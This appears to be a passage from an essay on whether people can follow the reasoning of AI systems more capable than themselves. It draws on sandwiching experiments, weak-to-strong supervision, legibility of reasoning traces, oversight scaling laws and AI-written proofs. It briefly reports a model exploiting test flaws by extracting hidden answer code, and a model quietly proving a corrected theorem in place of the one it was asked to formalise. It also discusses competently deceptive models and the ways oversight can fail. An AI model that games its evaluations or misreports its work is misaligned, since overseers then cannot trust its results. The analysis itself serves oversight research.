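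A correct answer does not show that a participant understood the model's reasoning. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that on MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that some of the gain came simply from people answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest.

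A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. With four options per question, someone who knew 43 percent of the answers and guessed the others would score about 57 percent, as the unaided participants did. Suppose she kept the answers she knew and copied the model on the others, and the model was right on 57.2 percent of those. She would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76,

and participants with the model scored 75.4 percent. The assumptions are crude, because people do not know exactly which of their answers are right. But the gain on MMLU can be explained without anyone having followed the model's reasoning.

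The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72 percent, somewhat below the actual 76.8 percent. Participants asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story, so they could check its claims against a text they understood. Someone reading a superintelligence's output could do the same only where the evidence was in a form people can read.

### When readers lack knowledge of their own

Recchia and colleagues then ran two larger experiments with questions that most people could not answer. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

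In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and could then change their answers. The model had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. Participants scored 55 percent before the conversations and 71 percent afterwards. They would have scored 75 percent by copying the model's original answers.

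On the question that the model had got wrong, 72 of the 192 participants (38 percent) reached the right answer, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model supported the right answer this time. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, combined information from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

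Before the conversation, half of the participants read arguments the model had written for both answers. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the others' did, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

Participants in the first experiment spent only about seven minutes on each question, so the second experiment gave participants more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. That group scored 73 percent and the other 74 percent, while GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

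One question shows how a person can follow an argument without being able to judge it. Participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4's explanation was that the two options differed in one word, that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream", and that the first option was therefore correct. This is easy to follow, but whether it is true depends on what the two words mean and whether the rest of the sentence is good Lojban, and the explanation establishes neither.

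Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments whose findings agree with these results. People and AI systems together usually did worse than the AI system alone when the system was better at the task, and usually did better than either alone when the people were better. People facing a superintelligence would be worse than it at nearly every task.

Cotra considered what would happen once models surpassed every human at a task, leaving no experts to mark the answers. She thought that a method that had worked in many fields, and for people at many levels of ability, would have a good chance of working for a model slightly better than the best humans. That is reasonable for a small step, but in every sandwiching experiment some people already have the ability that the readers lack. The experts who mark the answers learned the subject with human brains. These experiments can therefore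 test what happens when readers lack knowledge or time, but not when they lack concepts that no human has, in the way that Conitzer's ants lacked concepts.

### Weak models as supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used small language models in place of people to test how much a strong model would learn from a supervisor that often made mistakes. Developers currently adjust models in training using human judgements of their output, but people may not be able to judge a superhuman model's output reliably.

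1. They trained a small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy. This model was the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new questions, and the researchers trained a large model, the student, on these labels, including the mistakes.
3. They trained the same large model on correct answers instead, to find out how well it could do. This score was the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

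PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. It does not reflect the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so scores of 88, 89 and 90 percent would also give 0.5.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, a result Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization. On 22 language tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. With the smallest supervisor, the median recovery was about 25 percent. It rose to nearly 80 percent when the researchers changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even where those answers contradicted the labels.

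Students did less well on other tasks. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of it. Students did worst at predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. There they usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap.

Burns and colleagues think students can outperform their supervisors because a large model already has most of the relevant knowledge, so the supervisor's labels only need to show it which task to perform. The supervisor never reads the student's reasoning. If the method worked on a superintelligence, people would have a system that answered more accurately than they could, but they would not understand its answers any better.

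The paper describes two differences between the experiment and the real case that could make its results too optimistic. One, which it calls *imitation saliency*, is that a superhuman model trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. If people trained it on their judgements, it might learn to predict what a human would say instead of giving the best answer it could. GPT-4 had not learned to imitate small models in this way, and larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did.

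The other is *pretraining leakage*. GPT-4's training text probably contained human answers to questions much like those in the tests, so the model had already seen examples of the performance the researchers wanted to elicit. A superhuman model might acquire its best abilities without seeing examples of them, which could make them harder to elicit. As a first check, Burns and colleagues used a weak image classifier to supervise a network whose initial training included no category labels. The network still did considerably better than its supervisor.

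They also propose checking whether results are similar when people, such as eight-year-olds, supervise today's strongest models. This would directly test whether small models can stand in for humans.

Some later researchers have studied what a weaker model can do with a stronger one's arguments. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) had a weak verifier try to catch misleading solutions from a stronger model, and reported that this kind of game made the stronger model's solutions more legible. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) reported that debate helps weak-to-strong generalization. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), which cites both studies, measured how much weak models were helped by reading stronger models' reasoning traces.

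### Small models finishing larger models' traces

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models on three datasets: 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admissions tests (LSAT).

The readers were two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and neither had special training in reasoning. The researchers gave them the first three sentences of a trace, then the first six, and so on up to the whole text. Each time, the small model continued from that point and gave an answer. If *a*(*x*) is the small models' accuracy after the first *x* percent of a trace, and the researchers measure it at *n* points, the main score is

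transfer utility = (1/*n*) × the sum of *a*(*x*) over all *n* points.

Suppose small models answer correctly 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the time after reading each successive quarter of one model's traces. The transfer utility is the average, 50 percent. If the figures for another model's traces are 10, 10, 10 and 90 percent, the transfer utility is only 30 percent, even though readers who finish those traces do better. This is because traces score higher when they help early. A separate score measures how evenly the help is spread, since a trace that gave away the answer in its first sentence would also have a high transfer utility.

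The researchers report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and its transfer utility. Traces from more accurate models therefore tended to help small models less, though the individual rankings are mixed.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
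| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model and came eleventh for transfer utility, while Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for transfer utility. The claim in the paper's abstract that the highest-performing models rank lowest is true of GPT-OSS-120B but not of Kimi-K2-Thinking.

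By the standard formula, the ranks in this table give a correlation of only about −0.17, or about +0.27 without OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. The reported −0.39 probably comes from counting each model's result on each dataset separately, as the paper's plot does. The paper's 95 percent confidence interval, −0.42 to −0.36, is far too narrow to describe uncertainty about reasoning models in general. If the 12 models were a random sample, the usual approximation would give an interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.2.

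Long traces helped small models more, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and transfer utility. OpenReasoning-32B, which came second, wrote 5,716 tokens on average, while Gemma-3-12B wrote 686. A concise model may leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. Length may not fully explain the result, because the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was still −0.37 after the researchers controlled for length. The ranking also stayed much the same when they excluded every portion of a trace in which the correct answer had already appeared.

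The researchers scored transfer utility only on problems that all 12 models had answered correctly. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes the problems that only the best models could solve, where a weaker reader is least likely to follow the reasoning. The grandmaster experiment had a similar limitation, since it tested only concepts that another AI agent had already learned.

The study also leaves out the most capable models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give outside researchers only summaries of their closed models' traces. A summary is written after the model has used its full trace to reach an answer, and it may omit steps a small model would need. Roytburg and colleagues therefore used only models whose full traces are available.

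To test whether small models could also find errors, the researchers had a larger model insert a wrong answer partway through some traces and carry it through to the end, then asked small models whether each trace was correct. In mathematics, when the small models flagged a trace as wrong, they were more often right if it came from a model with high transfer utility (a correlation of 0.90 for Phi-3-Mini). For the logic puzzles, high transfer utility went with fewer false alarms but not with more errors found. For the science questions, no relationship remained after the researchers controlled for length. They think mathematics and science differ because a reader can rework a calculation from the trace, but checking a scientific claim often requires facts that the trace omits and a small model lacks.

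### Do small models fail for the reasons people fail?

Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers, and they acknowledge that legibility may differ between people and models. There is some reason to expect this, because DeepSeek-R1's traces ranked third for helping small models, but people in Bhambri and colleagues' study found them the hardest to follow of four kinds. A person may stop reading a long trace, even though its length gives a small model more chances to pick up something useful.

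The small models also received the reasoning differently from how a human reader would. The researchers inserted the partial trace where the small model's own reply would go, and the model continued it as if it were its own output. This setup gave the model no reason to question the text and no way to get clarification. A person reading a machine's reasoning knows it is not their own, and can reread a step or look for a counterexample.

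Some of the small models' failures have little to do with understanding. On the logic puzzles, Phi-3-Mini gave no usable answer in 14.8 percent of its continuations, even when prompted again for one. Excluding these cases barely changed the ranking. Rankings were also similar with a somewhat stronger reader, OLMo-3-7B, so the result does not depend on the quirks of one small model. But these readers are all language models trained on similar text, so their agreement is weak evidence about people.

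Small models may be useful for predicting which forms of help will work for people, even if they cannot predict how much people will understand. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which weak language models judged a stronger model's answers. Showing the judges arguments for both sides brought no consistent overall advantage, but it helped when the stronger model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues saw the same pattern with people. However, when the stronger model was right, seeing both sides made the weak models less accurate, and people showed no such loss.

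People also have resources that the small models lacked, such as time. Each small model had 1,024 tokens to finish a problem, while a team studying a superintelligence's plan might have months. Roytburg and colleagues did not test whether a higher token limit would have helped. More time would probably help a small model less than it would help a person, who could use it to learn a new subject.

Tools help when they supply what the reader is missing. The small models could not look up the facts they needed to check the science traces, as a person with a search engine could. But the expertise to interpret facts is harder to find than the facts themselves. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment had a search engine and 20 minutes, and still did no better than the model they were checking. In QuALITY, by contrast, a participant could find the relevant passage and understand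 it at once.

Expertise may make the largest difference. Bowman and colleagues excluded their two strongest participants because the experiment needed readers weaker than the model. With a superintelligence, the strongest readers would matter most, since a government or company could choose its reviewers from the whole world. Results from the average participant in a sandwiching experiment, or from a model with a billion parameters, show little about what those reviewers could follow.

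Combining people's answers improved scores even without discussion. Bowman and colleagues pooled the answers of four people and gave more weight to confident ones, so one person who was nearly certain could outvote three who were hesitant. On QuALITY, this raised the score of people working with the model from 76.8 to 86.0 percent. On MMLU, the gain was only 2.6 points, perhaps because people who lacked the same knowledge had accepted the same false claims. Roytburg and colleagues averaged their small models' results and did not let the models work together. None of these experiments let participants divide up a long argument or question one another's interpretations, as a real team could.

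For all these reasons, small models may do worse than people would across a similar capability gap. But the tests could also make a superintelligence's reasoning look easier to follow than it would be. Small and large language models learn from much the same human writing, so a small model reading a larger one's trace rarely meets unfamiliar words, methods or concepts, though it may fail to carry out a step. A superintelligence's machine-native reasoning might contain many concepts that are absent from human writing. Nobody knows which of these two errors is larger.

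Researchers could measure part of the difference by giving the same partial traces to people. They would choose logic puzzles that the participants could not solve unaided, show each person the first half of a trace from one of the 12 models, and record how many then found the answer. Some participants would work alone for ten minutes, some would have an hour and a search engine, and some would work in groups of three. If the success rates of people working alone for ten minutes put the 12 models in the same order as Phi-3-Mini's and Llama's did, but the groups' success rates put them in a different order, small models would be a reasonable substitute for a hurried reader but a poor one for a team.

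## Extrapolating from current models to more capable ones

Roytburg and colleagues tested traces from 12 models that differed a good deal in accuracy, so their results give some idea of how legibility changes as models improve. An experimenter could collect similar results from human readers and extrapolate the trend to models more capable than those tested. This doesn't require simulating a superintelligence, because every passage the readers see comes from a real model reasoning at its own level. No one appears to have published such an extrapolation for human comprehension, but researchers have already built most of what it would require.

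### From measurements to a forecast

The experimenter first needs a scale of capability. Accuracy on a fixed test is the simplest, but it stops at 100 percent, so it cannot distinguish a superintelligence from a weaker model that also answers every question correctly. Ratings like those used in chess have no upper limit, but they measure only the difference between two players, and their zero point is arbitrary. On either scale, the experimenter has to guess where a superintelligence would fall.

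Next, the researcher measures legibility at several points along the capability scale. The readers of each model's reasoning come from the same population, have the same amount of time and take the same comprehension test. Choosing the problems is harder, because those that even the weakest model can solve do not bring out the strongest model's best reasoning. If stronger models get harder problems, readers may do worse because of the problems rather than the model's reasoning. A compromise is to give each pair of neighbouring models some problems that both can solve, with harder sets further up the scale.

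She then fits a curve to the scores, extends it to the target and states how wrong the extension could be. The last step is the hardest, as an example with invented data shows. Five models have abilities of 10 to 50 on some scale, and the score is the percentage of readers who can apply a model's idea to a new problem. One forecaster draws a straight line, score = 93 − 0.7*x*, where *x* is ability. Another thinks that comprehension levels off at 40 percent, and that the distance above 40 halves with every 30 points of ability:

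score = 40 + 60 × 2^(−*x*/30).

| Ability of model | Measured score (invented) | Straight line | Levelling curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87 | 86 | 87.6 |
| 20 | 78 | 79 | 77.8 |
| 30 | 72 | 72 | 70.0 |
| 40 | 64 | 65 | 63.8 |
| 50 | 59 | 58 | 58.9 |
| 100 | none | 23 | 46.0 |

The straight-line and curved forecasts both typically miss the data by about 0.9 points, so the measurements give no reason to prefer either. At an ability of 100, twice the highest measured, fewer than a quarter of readers would follow the model according to the line, and nearly half would according to the curve. The forecasts differ even more at higher abilities, since the line reaches zero at about 133 and the curve never falls below 40%.

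A standard error does not solve this problem. If the uncertainty in each measured score is *σ*, the uncertainty in the height of the fitted line at ability *x* is

*σ* × √(1/5 + (*x* − 30)²/1,000).

Here 5 is the number of models, 30 is their average ability, and 1,000 is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The uncertainty is 0.45*σ* at an ability of 30 and 2.26*σ* at 100, five times as large. With 100 readers per model, *σ* is a little over four points, and the 95 percent range at 100 runs from about 4 to 42 percent. The other forecaster's 46 percent lies outside this range because the calculation assumes a straight line and so leaves out any uncertainty about the shape of the relationship.

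Collecting more data inside the measured range would help slowly, because the curve bends so little between 10 and 50. The experimenter would need about 1,500 readers per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the bend.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faces the same choice of curve when it projects *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Horizons have grown exponentially, but the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when an S-curve is fitted to only its early part, small changes in the data can give "wildly different asymptotes". METR therefore fits an exponential, which describes past growth well but cannot show when growth will slow.

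### Success as a function of the gap

Comprehension depends on both the reader and the model, so an experimenter may want to plot it against the capability gap between them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for doing this with AI overseers. It treats oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker player, and a Houdini that tries to get past it.

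In their debate game, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge reads the transcript and picks a side. The judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. The judge cannot see the article that some of the questions are about. The researchers tried different models in each role and recorded how often the judge was right. From these results they gave every model two ratings, one as a judge (*E*_G) and one as a debater (*E*_H), chosen so that the formula used for chess ratings fits the results as closely as possible:

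probability that the judge wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

A judge with the same rating as the debaters wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9 percent.

The researchers then plotted each rating against the model's general ability. They expected a flat stretch where models are too weak to play at all, a rising stretch, and a second flat stretch where extra ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. Because real data may cover only part of this shape, they compared versions with and without the flat stretches using the Akaike information criterion, 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of adjustable quantities in the curve and *L* is the probability it gives to the data. The version with the lowest value is preferred, so a more complicated curve is chosen only if it fits the data well enough to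 offset the increase in *k*.

In the invented example, this rule would choose the straight line, which has two adjustable quantities while the levelling curve has three. The rule is a sensible way to avoid reading patterns into noise, but here it would commit the forecaster to predicting 23 percent at an ability of 100 because a line is simpler.

To adapt the method to human comprehension, an experimenter would replace the judge's verdict with a comprehension test and have several groups of readers, such as school leavers, graduates and specialists, read reasoning from every model. She could then widen the gap in ability by using less able readers as well as more capable models. The drawback is that the formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so it gives the same result for a school leaver reading a current model as for a specialist reading a system that exceeds her by the same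 amount. The two cases may differ because, as with sandwiching, only the specialist might lack a concept that nobody has.

The method's measure of general ability would also need changing. Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. They warn that these ratings may partly reflect what people like rather than how intelligent a model is. This would be a serious flaw in a study of comprehension, because people may prefer answers that they find easy to read. The ability scale would then partly measure legibility, which it was supposed to explain.

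The models also covered a narrow range of Arena ratings, from 1103 to 1377, so no two differed by more than 274 points. The success rates in the paper's abstract for a gap of 400 points are therefore extrapolations, and they assume that the ratings do not level off.

### Two correlations with opposite signs

Two findings from 2026 seem to conflict. Roytburg and colleagues' correlation of −0.39 suggests that more accurate models write traces that help weaker models less. CogGym, a project that gives the same psychology experiments to people and AI models, found a correlation of +0.72 between how accurate a model was relative to people and how closely its answers resembled theirs.

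*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 50 models on 258 commonsense reasoning experiments from 100 published papers. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame each person deserves when several contributed to a bad outcome. The main score is *R*², the squared correlation between people's average answers and the model's, which is 1 for a perfect match. The best model scored 0.59 on experiments presented as text. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other half gave 0.93.

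Only 11 of the experiments had published accuracy figures. On these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73 percent and people averaged 79 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Where Gemini did better relative to people, its answers also tended to match theirs more closely, with a correlation of 0.72. Because there were so few experiments, the 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.19 to 0.93.

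Averaging the correlations of −0.39 and 0.72 would be meaningless because they measure different relationships. In the legibility study, each data point is one model's result on one set of problems. In the CogGym result, each point is an experiment and the model is always Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the correlation does not show what happens as models become more capable. The legibility study also measures whether a small model can finish a problem from part of a trace, while CogGym measures whether a model gives the same answers as people. Matching people's answers does not show that people could learn from how the model reached them.

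Both findings could therefore be true of the same model, which might give increasingly human-like answers while its reasoning traces became less useful to weaker readers. Human-like answers would make the model easier to predict, but only because a reader could ask what she would say herself, without understanding the model's reasoning.

The positive correlation may also depend on people being good at the tasks. When people are usually right, a model has to be right to resemble them. Wu and colleagues take the result as a sign that superhuman ability does not make models less human-like, but on average Gemini was no better than people in these experiments. On questions that most people get wrong, greater accuracy would make a model's answers less like theirs.

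In CogGym, among models whose weights are public, the match with human answers on text experiments rises with the logarithm of model size (a correlation of 0.81). Wu and colleagues extend such trends beyond the largest model and shade a 95 percent band around each extension. Like the range in the invented example, the bands are reliable only if the relationship keeps its shape, which it cannot do forever because *R*² has a maximum of 1.

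### Ability is not one line

So far the horizontal axis has been a single number. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any such number depends on an arbitrary choice. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them, so two equally plausible formulas could give the same system quite different ratings.

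The choice of capability measure can reverse a trend in legibility. Suppose that model A scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in law, while model B scores 60 and 76. Readers can follow 40 percent of A's reasoning and 60 percent of B's. If both subjects count equally, A leads by 70 to 68, so the more capable model is less legible. If law counts three times as much as mathematics, B leads by 72 to 60, and the more capable model is also easier to follow.

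Current models are this uneven. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because the models' vision is poor. More recently, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

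Chilson and Schwitzgebel also separate how capable a system is from how much it thinks like us. They call human thinking familiar intelligence and expect AI to be strange intelligence, which mixes superhuman skill with errors that few people would make. One example is an image classifier that mislabels a picture after changes too slight for a person to see. They cite Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that humans cannot perceive. These classifiers are far from superintelligent, but people still cannot follow how they reach a label. If strangeness causes the difficulty, a plot of comprehension against ability omits the most important variable.

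The objection is weaker against a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A system that beats today's models at everything ranks above them however one weights the subjects, but its distance from them and the slope of any trend leading there still depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a system with uneven abilities is much more likely. An experimenter can avoid most of the problem by forecasting performance in only one subject, such as competition mathematics.

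### Changes in how models are built

Extrapolating a trend across existing models also assumes that developers will keep training models the same way. Roytburg and colleagues say that present measures of legibility largely reflect training choices, since developers rarely train for legibility directly. They attribute the condensed reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B to an emphasis on efficiency. A forecast could therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. If a company started to reward clear reasoning, its next model could be much more legible than the trend predicts, while a model that did more of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of text could be much less legible.

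Comparing models from the same family removes some of this variation. Roytburg and colleagues tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Gemma-3. In all three pairs, the more accurate model ranks lower for transfer utility, by one or two places out of 12. This matches the overall trend, but all three pairs would match it by chance one time in eight. DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite pattern, since it is more accurate than a smaller model trained on its output and ranks seven places higher.

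A stricter comparison keeps the model the same and varies how much it reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which can reason at four levels of effort, from none to high. It tested whether each model's explanations of its own answers helped other language models predict what that model would do. More effort made Claude's explanations slightly more helpful but made no difference to GPT-5.2's. The design would also suit human readers, but it covers only a limited range of capability because the underlying model stays the same.

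Comparisons among current models cannot rule out a sudden drop in human comprehension at some higher level of capability. Someone who measured the volume of water between 20 and 90 degrees Celsius would find a smooth curve and no sign that it boils at 100. Comprehension might drop suddenly if a later system begins to rely on concepts absent from human writing.

### Measures that run out

Extrapolation needs a scale that is still reliable at the top of the measured range, and METR's was not reliable for the most capable models in 2026. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

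METR estimates a model's horizon by plotting its success rate against task length and finding where the fitted curve crosses 50 percent. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or longer. For a model that succeeds at most of these, the crossing point depends on a few very long tasks or lies beyond them all. A forecaster who used that horizon as her scale of ability would be extrapolating from a figure that is itself an extrapolation.

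Task lengths are also uncertain, since they come from timing a few people or from an expert's estimate. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for this might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, but could not rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent. A measured horizon of 16 hours might really be about 11 hours, or as little as 6.

In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts to cheat.

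Newsroom America reports that METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. These raise the limit on the capabilities METR can measure but don't remove it. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

A ceiling on test scores can distort a trend before anyone notices. Suppose three models improve in equal steps but score 96, 98 and 99 percent on a test that is nearly too easy for them. Human comprehension of their reasoning falls steadily from 60 to 50 to 40 percent. Plotted against test accuracy, comprehension drops by five points for each point of accuracy and then by ten, so the steady decline appears to be speeding up.

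A measure of comprehension can also reach its ceiling or floor. Emmons and colleagues' legibility scores for five models were all between 97 and 100 percent, leaving almost no room to show that one model is easier to follow than another. At the other extreme, once no readers pass a test, it cannot measure any further decline.

### What the next model can refute

Extrapolation can go wrong in many ways, but unlike asking a model to imitate a superintelligence, it makes predictions that results from the next model can prove wrong. In the invented example, the straight line predicts a score of 44 percent for a model with an ability of 70, and the levelling curve predicts 52 percent. If neither prediction had a margin of error, testing about 300 readers would usually be enough to tell which was right. An imitation can't be tested this way, because if next year's model reasons quite differently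 from it, its defenders can say that next year's model is not a superintelligence either.

Extrapolations of time horizons have already been tested against later models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and reported that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. At the seven-month rate, the best models would have reached between six and seven hours by May 2026. That was too low, since METR was by then already warning about measurements above 16 hours.

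The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the faster trends now overestimate progress. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR may still have measured its own tasks accurately, since real work is messier, but the gap is evidence against using the trend to forecast what AI will do in a research laboratory, as many people have done.

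A forecaster could test a prediction of comprehension in the same way if she published it before the next model came out and specified the readers, the problems and the range of scores that would count as a failure. Otherwise she could choose a curve afterwards to fit the result. Even a successful prediction would extend the evidence only a short way. If the model with an ability of 70 scored 52 percent, she could discard the straight line, but she would have confirmed the levelling curve only as far as 70. A new threshold or a change in training could still alter the trend before 100.

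## Mathematicians reading proofs produced by AI in 2026

Outside games, people have rarely had the chance to follow machine reasoning that reached a result no human had obtained. Mathematicians had several chances in 2026, when AI systems produced proofs for problems that had been open for decades. Nobody designed these episodes as experiments or tested the readers' comprehension, so the evidence is what the readers said and published, and how long it took them.

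People who read such a proof may verify and understand it, verify it without understanding it, understand it and find it wrong, or never finish reading it. Verifying without understanding used to be rare because only someone who followed a proof could check it, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out. Software now makes it easy to verify a proof without understanding it.

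### What a Lean proof settles

The software is usually Lean, a programming language in which people or AI models write theorems and proofs as code. Lean checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Formalisation is the translation of a proof into such code.

Someone has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, because a proof checker will also accept code that proves an easier theorem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes this as the crucial part of verification that humans must still do.

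A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression is 1. The user asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned code that passed but used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem now had a computer-checked proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

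### The unit distance problem: verified and understood

Given *n* points on a plane, one can count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, and a point in the middle has four partners. If the spacing shrinks to a fifth of a unit, a point in the middle of a large grid has 12 partners. Some are five steps away in a straight line, and the others are three steps away in one direction and four in the other. Both kinds are one unit away because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², so counting distances in the grid becomes a question about whole numbers.

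In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than such grids. Park (2026) recounts in *Automation Without Understanding* that OpenAI announced on 20 May that a general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. The model used class field towers, a tool that number theorists had developed for quite different purposes, to find families of arrangements that exceed Erdős's proposed limit.

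Nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the day the proof became public, in which they verified the argument and rewrote it in the language of their field. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the most prestigious journal in the subject. The nine had evidently seen the proof before the public did, so the publication dates do not show how long their work took.

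Park reports that experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before other mathematicians could absorb it. Another of the nine, Will Sawin, wrote a paper in May called *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. The title suggests that he had taken the idea further, which is better evidence that he understood it than any statement that he did.

The nine understood the proof, but outsiders could not read how the model had found it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the company had released the model's reasoning and anyone could look at it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI had released a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model.

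People verified this proof with little help from Lean. One team completed a formalisation, but it assumed the two deepest results from number theory without proving them, because Lean's libraries did not yet contain the necessary background.

### The Navier–Stokes proof: unread at first

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. In a standard form they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* = Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0,

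where *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure and *f* is an outside force. The term Δ*u* represents viscosity, which smooths the motion out. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, each with a reward of $1 million.

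On 8 September OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then formalised it in 17 hours. The proof is for a fluid acted on by a smooth external force, which the official problem statement allows. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says that most people have the unforced version in mind. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

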